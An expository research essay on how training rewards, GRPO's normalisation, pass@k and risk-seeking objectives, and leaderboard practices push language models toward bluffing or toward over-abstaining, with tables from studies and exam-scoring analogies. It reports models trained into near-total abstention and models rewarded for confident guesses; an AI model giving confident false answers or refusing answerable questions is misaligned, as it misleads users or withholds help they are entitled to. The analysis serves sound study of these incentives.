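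Several studies come close to this comparison. *KARL* compares the binary reward, which eliminated abstention, with a three-way reward that also subtracts a point for errors. Under the three-way reward, models abstained so often early in training that they stopped learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the credit for abstaining across several models and datasets. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Damani and colleagues also compared a binary reward with an alternative, but mainly to see whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

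In the most extreme result, from *To Answer or to Abstain*, agents trained from scratch abstained 99.9% of the time when they earned a fixed credit of just 0.05 for doing so. A small change in the reward can therefore have a large effect on behaviour, which is good evidence that rewards help determine how often a model abstains. But an agent that declines nearly everything hasn't learned which questions it can answer. To find out whether a reward reduces bluffing in a useful way, researchers have to check which questions the model declines as well as how many.

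## Does the training algorithm itself reward risk?

A binary reward doesn't favour long shots over likely answers, but the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model might.

### How GRPO compares answers

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group by giving it a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

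Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A larger number means a stronger push.

Suppose that a model writes 16 answers and only one is correct. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the correct answer gets about +3.87 and each of the others about −0.26. Some developers leave out the division, which gives +0.94 and −0.06 instead. The figures change with the number of correct answers:

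| Correct, out of 16 | Each correct answer, with division | Each other answer, with division | Each correct answer, no division | Each other answer, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 | −0.94 |

With a binary reward, an abstention gets the same advantage as a wrong answer, and *TruthRL* (2025) reports that training with this reward quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing.

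The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the failed guesses offset most of the +3.87 that a lucky guess receives. If one of the 16 answers is "I don't know" and the other 15 are guesses, one of them correct, the guesses get about +0.02 each on average, while the abstention gets −0.26. Without the division, both figures are about a quarter as large, but the ratio between them is the same. On any one question with right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes the strength of the training signal but not its direction.

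Dividing by the standard deviation does change how much each question influences training. With the division, the advantages for a question answered correctly once in 16 attempts add up, ignoring their signs, to 48% of the total for a question answered correctly half the time, compared with 23% without it. But the division gives the same boost to questions the model almost always gets right, so it doesn't specifically favor those the model rarely gets right. If every answer earns the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the learning signal breaks down.

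*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a proof that when two strategies earn equal reward, GRPO converges on the one that succeeds more reliably. This also counts against the idea that GRPO favors risk.

### A contest between a guess and an abstention

The division has a larger effect once wrong answers lose points. In the smallest possible group, with one guess and one abstention, whichever earns more gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. The payoff depends only on rank, so a gap of a tenth of a point has the same effect as a gap of ten points. A guess therefore gains on average if it is more likely than not to be right, whatever the penalty for an error.

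In larger groups, the size of the penalty counts for more. The table shows the confidence threshold above which training favours guessing, first as the penalty alone would set it and then with the division:

| Penalty for an error | Threshold set by the penalty | One guess, one abstention | Eight guesses, eight abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 50% | 19% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 71% |

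In these examples, the division pulls the threshold towards 50%, so it makes a model bolder when the penalty is high and more cautious when the penalty is low.

Experiments have found the cautious effect. *EchoSpec* (2026) proves that in a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages are the same for every penalty above zero. If four of 16 answers are abstentions and the other 12 are wrong, each abstention gets +1.73 and each error −0.58, whether an error costs 0.1 points or ten. Search agents trained with a penalty of 0.1 soon abstained on 61% to 79% of questions they could have answered. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the size of the penalty affected how strongly training favoured abstention.

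The same arithmetic helps explain why models in the *KARL* experiments stopped answering under a three-way reward. Early in training, many groups contain no correct answer. In those groups, an abstention scores highest, so it gets a positive advantage.

All the answers share one average, so changing the credit for abstaining also affects correct answers. *TIAR* (2026) tested a reward that gave more credit for abstaining on hard questions. This raised the group average and so reduced the advantage of correct answers, but accuracy fell by only 0.76%.

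The comparison with a contest has limits even where the payoff depends only on rank. One model writes all the answers in a group independently, so no answer starts ahead or behind, and none is written in response to the others. There is no decision about whether to gamble, as there might be for a trailing weightlifter or fund manager. The update changes the one model that wrote all the answers, and only makes some kinds of answer more common in future.

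### How honest forecasts became extreme

GRPO's division can favour boldness when the outcome of a question depends on chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to state the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability, so the reward itself does not favour exaggeration.

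The first experiment used 10,000 invented questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. A very simple model chose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category. Under GRPO, it learned to forecast 1% whenever the true probability was below 50%, and 99% whenever it was above.

In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real biological experiments. Given a gene and a pattern of gene activity, it estimated the probability that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the pattern. The researchers tested it on genes it hadn't seen in training. They compared GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the group's spread, and with two other algorithms that also leave out this step. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others, and PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

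| Algorithm | Calibration error, invented questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, invented questions | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

Accuracy here measures only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. It was almost the same for all four methods, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the overconfidence. Removing the division was enough to fix the overconfidence, so the division was the cause.

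This is because all the forecasts in a group face the same outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on that outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of the forecasts in a group say 60% and half say 80%. If the event happens, the 80% forecasts earn slightly more than the others, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.14. If it doesn't happen, they earn much less, and the standard deviation is 0.35. The larger loss should offset the smaller but more frequent gain, and without the division, training would very slightly favour the forecast of 60%.

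Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal, so the bolder forecasts get +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. As in the comparison between a guess and an abstention, the size of the losses no longer matters, only how often they happen. Here the bolder forecasts win 70% of the time, so training favours them.

Bereket and Leskovec show that the division is approximately equivalent to changing the probabilities of the outcomes. If the true probability is p, and the rewards have standard deviation σ₁ when the event happens and σ₀ when it doesn't, GRPO gives the two outcomes weights proportional to

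p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀

In the example, the model learns as if the event had an 85% chance of happening rather than 70%. Once its forecasts have risen to 80% and 90%, it learns as if the chance were 93%. The more overconfident the model becomes, the more strongly training pushes it towards overconfidence.

### When the distortion is not overconfidence

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this derivation to questions with more than two possible outcomes. Training then favours the forecast obtained by dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs, then rescaling the results to add up to one. This forecast matches the true probabilities only if the spread is the same for every outcome. Otherwise, the division can make the forecast more extreme or flatter, or move probability from one outcome to another.

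Forecasts are sure to become more extreme if more likely outcomes always have smaller spreads, but this need not be true. If the forecasts in the earlier example had been 30% and 40%, the model would have learned as if the chance were 56%, which is too low. The distortion therefore depends on what the model already tends to forecast. The proof also covers only a single update with a very large group and fixed evidence, not a whole training run.

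Ye and colleagues tested the effect by training GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model than Qwen3-4B, to search the news and forecast real events. They trained it with and without the division under two different scoring rules. They then measured the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities and runs here from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2:

| Reward used in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
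|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Some of the difference in the first row comes from unusable answers, which count as the worst possible forecasts. Out of 3,188 answers, 121 were unusable with the division and three without it. In the second row the numbers were similar, at 10 and 13, so unusable answers can't explain the gap there. In both cases the division made the forecasts too extreme without significantly changing how often the most likely outcome was correct. The theory allows other distortions, but both groups of researchers found overconfidence in practice.

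These experiments used rewards for stated probabilities, not the binary reward. They show that an algorithm can favor boldness even when the reward doesn't. They don't show that GRPO makes a model sound more confident when it answers a factual question.

### Training for the best of several answers

Some developers deliberately train a model to get at least one of several attempts right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, so ordinary accuracy is pass@1. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being correct, pass@8 is about 57%. The measure makes sense for tasks such as programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that works.

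In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) turn this measure into a reward. They divide a model's answers into sets of k and give every answer in a set the reward of the best one, so a wrong answer is rewarded if its set also contains a correct one. In a more efficient version, they calculate the average effect over all possible sets.

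When one of 16 answers is correct and the answers are grouped in sets of four, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.12. If eight are correct, these figures become +0.20 and −0.20. If 13 or more are correct, every set of four contains a correct answer, and the model learns nothing more from that question. Training therefore concentrates on harder questions.

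Chen and colleagues found that a model's wrong answers became more varied under pass@k training, whereas under ordinary training it kept making similar attempts. Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) mostly didn't fall. On a set of puzzles, ordinary training raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 4.7% to 12.9%, and pass@k training raised it to 17.9%. For a larger version of the model, the results were nearly equal, at 45.2% and 44.5%.

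More varied answers aren't the same as more bluffing. The variety might even make bluffs easier to detect, because a researcher who repeats a question can see the answers change. But someone who asks once sees a single answer, and these results don't show whether that answer expresses doubt.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* how training for pass@k affects each question. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, training for pass@k pushes it in the same direction as ordinary training, but multiplies the push by k(1 − p)^(k−1). For pass@8, this multiplier is about 90 times as large for a question the model gets right 5% of the time as for one it gets right half the time.

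With right-or-wrong rewards, pass@k training shifts the existing pressure to guess toward questions where guesses usually fail. That could increase bluffing, because confident answers are least justified on those questions, even though the training doesn't make guessing more attractive relative to abstaining on any one question.

Pass@k training can also make single answers worse. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs and tested it on 500 new problems. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. This resembles a gamble, because the average result fell while the chance of at least one success rose. The researchers attribute the drop in pass@1 to interference between questions. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so changes that help with hard ones can hurt on easy ones.

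Their model already solved most of the problems, whereas the smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained on puzzles started with very low accuracy, so it had less accuracy to lose. That may explain why one study found a loss and the other a gain.

### Algorithms that seek risk on purpose

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, designed a version of GRPO that is explicitly risk-seeking. Instead of the average reward, it maximises

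(1/β) × log(average of e^(β × reward))

When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As β grows, the best results count for more, until only the maximum matters. This is meant to stop a model from settling too early for a mediocre method. In a simple test with 100 options, a program that started near an option worth 0.6 never found the one worth 1.0 under ordinary training, but found it when β was 4 or more. On six mathematics benchmarks, the method improved pass@k and did at least as well as ordinary training on pass@1.

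The method leaves out GRPO's division. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) also leaves it out when adapting the method to language models that fill in a text gradually instead of writing it from start to finish.

With right-or-wrong rewards, even this algorithm has no riskier option to favor, but a penalty for errors creates one. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, setting β to 4 lowers the confidence needed to answer from 75% to about 2%. Using this algorithm would therefore cancel most of the penalty's effect.

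The closest match to a real contest is max@K, which extends pass@k to rewards other than 0 and 1 by counting only the highest reward among K answers. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) analyses training methods for this objective. In one common form, an answer gets credit only for the amount by which it beats the best of the others. Unlike the prize in a pure rank contest, this credit depends on the margin of victory, but all losing answers get the same credit, however far behind they are.

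A penalty for errors then deters guessing much less, because a wrong guess doesn't lower the group's score if any other answer in the group is an abstention. Suppose that a guess is right 10% of the time, and that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and an abstention scores 0. A guess loses 2.6 points on average, so a model trained on its average score should always abstain. A model trained on the best of eight independent answers would score highest by guessing on about 65% of its attempts. Anyone who then asked it once would have about a 58% chance of getting a wrong answer.

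Takashiro and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems, where it improved pass@256 over an earlier method. Researchers could test whether such training encourages bluffing by training two copies of a model with the same penalty for errors, one on its average score and the other on its best score out of eight attempts. They could then compare how often each copy abstains when allowed only one attempt.

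## Do leaderboards shape which models are built and released?

A developer can also build several versions of a model, test them all and release the one with the highest score. If the score rewards guessing, this could favour a version that bluffs.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a leaderboard that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena converts the votes into scores with a formula like the one used for chess ratings, so a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that by June 2026 its paid evaluation service was earning at a rate of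 $100 million a year.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, along with other records covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models. The researchers found that some developers could enter many unreleased versions under code names, look at the scores and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested at least 27 versions this way before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate image leaderboard. The researchers found no private entries from academic laboratories.

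They then tried the method themselves. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but their two figures, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20, can't both be right.

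LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may test as many versions as the system can handle, under a policy LMArena published in March 2024. It argues that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error, and that the simulated gains came from an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. LMArena calculates that a developer that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain only about 11 points, which new votes would gradually remove. It also defends private testing as a good way for developers to find their best models.

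### What the best of ten gains

The size of the gain depends on how much the scores vary. If ten versions are equally good and their measured scores differ only by luck, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. The gain grows slowly with more versions:

| Versions tested | Average gain, in standard deviations | Gain if the standard deviation is 5 points | Gain if it is 10 points |
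|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

LMArena's figure of an 11-point gain from 50 versions fits a standard deviation of about 5 points. A 100-point gain from ten versions would require a standard deviation of about 65, far more than luck in the voting could produce. The margins of error in the Cohere experiment, about 20 points either way, suggest a standard deviation of about 10. A 17-point gap between identical copies would then be unremarkable, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score still benefits from it.

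LMArena is right that new votes remove luck, but they don't remove real differences between versions. Suppose the versions' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck has the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of ten versions will score about 22 points above the average version, and about half of that lead will remain however many new votes are cast.

A developer therefore benefits from varying its attempts. Ten versions with a true standard deviation of 30 points would yield a best version about 46 points above their average, so the variety is worthwhile even if using unusual methods lowers that average by 20 points. Private testing encourages leaders as well as laggards to experiment because they can discard their failures, whereas a leader in an ordinary contest has reason to avoid risks.

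Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every version's score and to limit private entries, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test multiple versions and receive the results privately. If a developer releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

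### From higher scores to more bluffing

Neither side in this dispute measured false statements, and Arena votes aren't accuracy scores. Voters may still reward bluffing, since people in the study by Nahar and colleagues preferred made-up answers to refusals. A developer that chose the version voters liked most could therefore select for bluffing without using an accuracy benchmark.

Selecting models by accuracy would more directly favour guessing. Suppose ten versions of a model know the same 60 answers on the invented test of 100 questions, but guess at different numbers of the other 40. The version with the highest accuracy will usually be one of those that guess the most. Retesting wouldn't correct this choice, because guessing at more questions raises a version's expected accuracy.

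There is some direct evidence that Arena influences what developers build. Arena tells visitors that AI companies test many variations before a release and that votes can influence which ones move forward, although Arena has a commercial interest in saying so. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to please human voters and that differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators complained that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they added the publicly available version as a separate entry. Such an entry misleads customers about quality but does not necessarily change how the released model behaves.

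Developers can also train on data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all its data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test of similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard might differ.

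### Why developers may never stop preparing for the test

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes competition between developers as a game. Each model has an underlying quality that the developers know but the benchmark's organiser doesn't. Each developer decides how much to spend on preparing its model for the benchmark. Its payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of preparation.

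Suppose that two models would score 70 and 68 without special preparation, that each extra point costs a million dollars, and that first place is worth ten million dollars more than second. If neither developer prepares, the weaker one can take the lead for a little over two million. The stronger one can then retake it by adding slightly more points than its rival's lead, and the two can keep overtaking each other until catching up would cost more than the prize is worth. One of them then stops spending. The other can save money by preparing less, but that makes it worthwhile for the one that stopped to start again.

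In a Nash equilibrium, no participant could do better by changing only their own choice. This example has no such equilibrium, and Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks generally create games without one. The proof applies only when developers choose definite spending levels, not when they choose at random. The result offers one explanation for why developers keep preparing models for particular tests, often in ways that outsiders can't see.

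In the remedy they analyse, called tune-before-test, the organiser trains every model on the same small set of examples of the benchmark's tasks before the evaluation. Further preparation then helps much less, because every model already has most of the benefit. If overtaking the stronger model now cost twelve million dollars in the example, the weaker model's developer would not pay for it. Under mild conditions, the game then has exactly one equilibrium, in which no developer does extra preparation and the models rank by quality. In the researchers' case study, once the organiser had trained each model for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

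Tune-before-test might also remove a bluffing model's advantage on an accuracy benchmark. If every model learned from the examples to attempt every question, the ranking would depend mainly on knowledge, as it did when Kalai and colleagues told two OpenAI models to guess. But the retrained copies would exist only for the test, and customers couldn't tell from the scores which released models admit ignorance.

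### Competing for a higher win rate

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume that developers want a high win rate rather than a high rank. In their model, each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Its payoff is its average chance of beating each rival, minus the cost. Developers with similar methods tend to produce models with similar strengths, while those with different advantages may specialise.

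Raman and colleagues compared this picture with Arena scores for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed. Those that trailed the leader by an extra 10 points improved by about 4.8 points more at their next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Some developers had lasting strengths, such as Cohere in creative writing. The researchers don't claim that the leaderboard caused any of this, since developers have many other reasons to fix weaknesses.

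These trends both support and weaken the contest argument. As the gaps narrow, a modest gamble is more likely to change who comes first. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on Arena in March 2026. But coming first seems far from winning the whole market. Raman and colleagues also examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, usage became less concentrated, and the effective number of developers, a measure that gives more weight to those with larger shares, rose by a factor of 2.7.

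Neither game includes a choice about how much risk to take or whether to guess. Chen and colleagues treat a score as the predictable result of quality and preparation, and Raman and colleagues treat capability as the predictable result of investment. Two related analyses also leave these choices out. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) shows that keeping the choice of test tasks secret can encourage a developer to improve its model more broadly. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. On one suite of 24 tasks, the typical model would need 22 if the leaderboard ranked models by win rate, but 13 if it used average scores.

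The option to take risks would matter less in the win-rate game than in a contest for first place. Suppose a developer is 100 points behind its only rival and can gamble on a method that is equally likely to raise or lower its score by 200 points. On Arena's scale, gambling would raise its expected win rate only from 36% to about 40%, but it would raise its chance of first place from zero to 50%. How much a developer gains from gambling therefore depends on whether its customers care about which model is first or about how often each model is better.

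### Leaderboards that charge for errors

AA-Omniscience ranks models by net score as well as by accuracy. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its figures for two leading models show how far the measures can diverge:

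| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Artificial Analysis lists both models' net scores, Fable's accuracy, and Carbon's hallucination rate. The other figures are approximate and calculated from these. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, between the other two.

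Out of every hundred questions, Fable got 68 right and 22 wrong, and mostly declined the other 10, so about 24% of its answers were false. Its hallucination rate is 69% because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the 32 questions it didn't get right. About 7% of Carbon's answers were false.

The rate can even rise when a model bluffs no more than before. If a model has 50 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 30 abstentions, its rate is 40%. If it then learns the answers to 15 of the questions it had declined, its rate rises to 57%, although it makes the same 20 errors. A low rate doesn't show that a model is useful either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%.

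The accuracy and hallucination rankings often differ. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked xAI's Grok 4 first on accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. When GPT-5.5 later led the accuracy ranking with 57%, none of the three most accurate entries was among the three with the lowest hallucination rates. The same is true of the current leaders.

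Rankings by accuracy and by net score have differed less consistently. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on net score, with 13 points, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its accuracy. When Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were the leading models, the top three entries were the same on both measures. A penalty of one point per error doesn't always change which model ranks first, because a model that gets many more answers right than its rivals can make more errors and still lead.

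### What the headline score rewards

Many readers will look only at Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10% of the index's weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate). Carbon scores about two points more than Fable on these two parts combined, despite its lower accuracy.

Under this formula, a model's score can fall when it correctly answers a question it would otherwise have declined. Suppose that, in every 100 questions, Fable correctly answered one that it now declines. The gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index. But its 22 errors would be divided by the 31 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 32, which would raise its hallucination rate by about two percentage points and subtract 0.11. For Carbon, attempting another question would raise its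 score on average if its chance of being right were above about 58%.

Another part of the same index rewards guessing. HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, also has a weight of 10% but is scored on plain accuracy. A developer seeking the best overall score would want a model that guesses on HLE-Diamond but declines to answer when unsure on the other test.

Some newer leaderboards penalise false statements in longer tasks. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark, gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, but the benchmark doesn't count towards Artificial Analysis' overall index. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported in October that Arena had added an alignment leaderboard, which checks for faults such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several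 OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

### What developers publish

Developers still advertise raw scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with results such as 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench. This shows that OpenAI expects high scores to impress customers, but it is weak evidence of a reward for bluffing, because a blind guess rarely solves a research-level mathematics problem.

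The same companies publish figures on errors in their system cards. OpenAI's card for Astra covers factual mistakes, and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a net score alongside the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Publishing these figures suggests that the companies care about more than raw accuracy, but they could still choose their models by accuracy. Mythos 5.1 was more accurate than Mythos 5 but had almost the same net score, so its release is consistent with choosing by either measure.

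Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, so wrong answers fell from about 40% to about 22% of all questions. Google released the newer model although it was slightly less accurate on this measure, much as OpenAI had released the more cautious GPT-5-mini after o4-mini. Neither company can have chosen models purely by accuracy on factual questions. Accuracy may still have influenced them. Outsiders see only the models that a company releases, so they wouldn't know if Google had rejected an even more cautious candidate for scoring a few points lower.

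## Penalties for errors and credit for abstaining

If accuracy scoring rewards guessing, an obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers or give points for abstaining. A leaderboard, a prompt or a training reward can do this. The arithmetic is the same in all three, but neither people nor models reliably respond to such scoring as intended.

### How a penalty sets the threshold

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

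p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better if p is greater than (1 − p) × L. Collecting the terms in p gives

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. The table shows it for four penalties, with the expected score of a fairly shaky answer and a fairly good one:

| Penalty for an error | Confidence threshold | Answer with a 60% chance of being right | Answer with an 80% chance of being right |
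|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Credit for abstaining can set the same threshold. A penalty of 3 gives scores of 1, 0 and −3 for a correct answer, an abstention and an error. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0. This doesn't change the best choice on any question or the ranking of any two models, so a penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit for abstaining. In general, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a penalty of L is equivalent to a credit of L/(1 + L), which equals the threshold.

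The rule is much older than language models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits it to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1966) had already worked out the best test-taking strategies for six ways of scoring exams.

### What exams show

Until 2016 the SAT, a US university entrance exam, subtracted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A blind guess won a point one time in five and lost a quarter of a point the other four times, so it gained nothing on average. But a student who could rule out three of the options gained 0.375 points on average by guessing between the other two.

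Such a penalty discourages blind guessing, but it also rewards boldness. Suppose two students can each narrow 20 questions down to two options. The bolder student guesses and scores 7.5 points more on average than the cautious one, who leaves the questions blank, although both know the same amount.

*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports an experiment that used practice questions from SAT history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but when there was one, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups were equally knowledgeable and confident. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap.

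Credit for blanks can have the same effect. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics tests that rewarded blanks on half of the questions. They found that female participants left more blanks than male participants on those questions, and that this hurt their scores.

The largest study followed Chile's removal of the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that the change reduced a large gap between men and women in the number of questions skipped. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high performers. But penalties didn't hurt women's results in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, in which more than 500 economics students in Spain took a final exam with penalties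 on randomly varied questions.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, recommended counting only right answers, the rule the SAT adopted in 2016. They argued that such scores depend less on test-takers' motives, their ability to judge their own uncertainty, and quirks in the questions.

This is a strong argument for an exam board, which wants to compare what people know and harms nobody by collecting wrong answers. It is weaker for chatbots, because their wrong answers go to users, and because a developer can change how readily a model answers, whereas an exam board can't change how nervous its students are. But penalties still make it harder to measure knowledge, because if two models know the same amount, the one whose caution happens to suit the penalty will score higher.

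### Telling models how they will be scored

Stating the penalty in the question lets a model adjust its caution. Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric and tested it in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without a scoring rule and then with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. For a penalty of 1, they told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 50% and explained that abstaining would earn half the credit of a correct answer.

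The researchers wanted to know whether the scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for made-up answers. In this remedy, a model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. If they don't, it says "I don't know". The table shows the average score per question without and with this check:

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
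|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the questions didn't state a rule, the check lowered accuracy for all four models. For Gemini, it removed about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 10 right ones. When the questions did state the rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

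At zero penalty, the rule was never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a different one, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. Some of the improvement at that setting therefore comes from a second attempt, which a developer could also use on an ordinary accuracy test. A stated rule lets a single system guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they do, so its developer doesn't have to give up accuracy to make it more careful.

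Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude had left about a third of the questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose nine points when the rule was to guess, much as GPT-5-mini's had.

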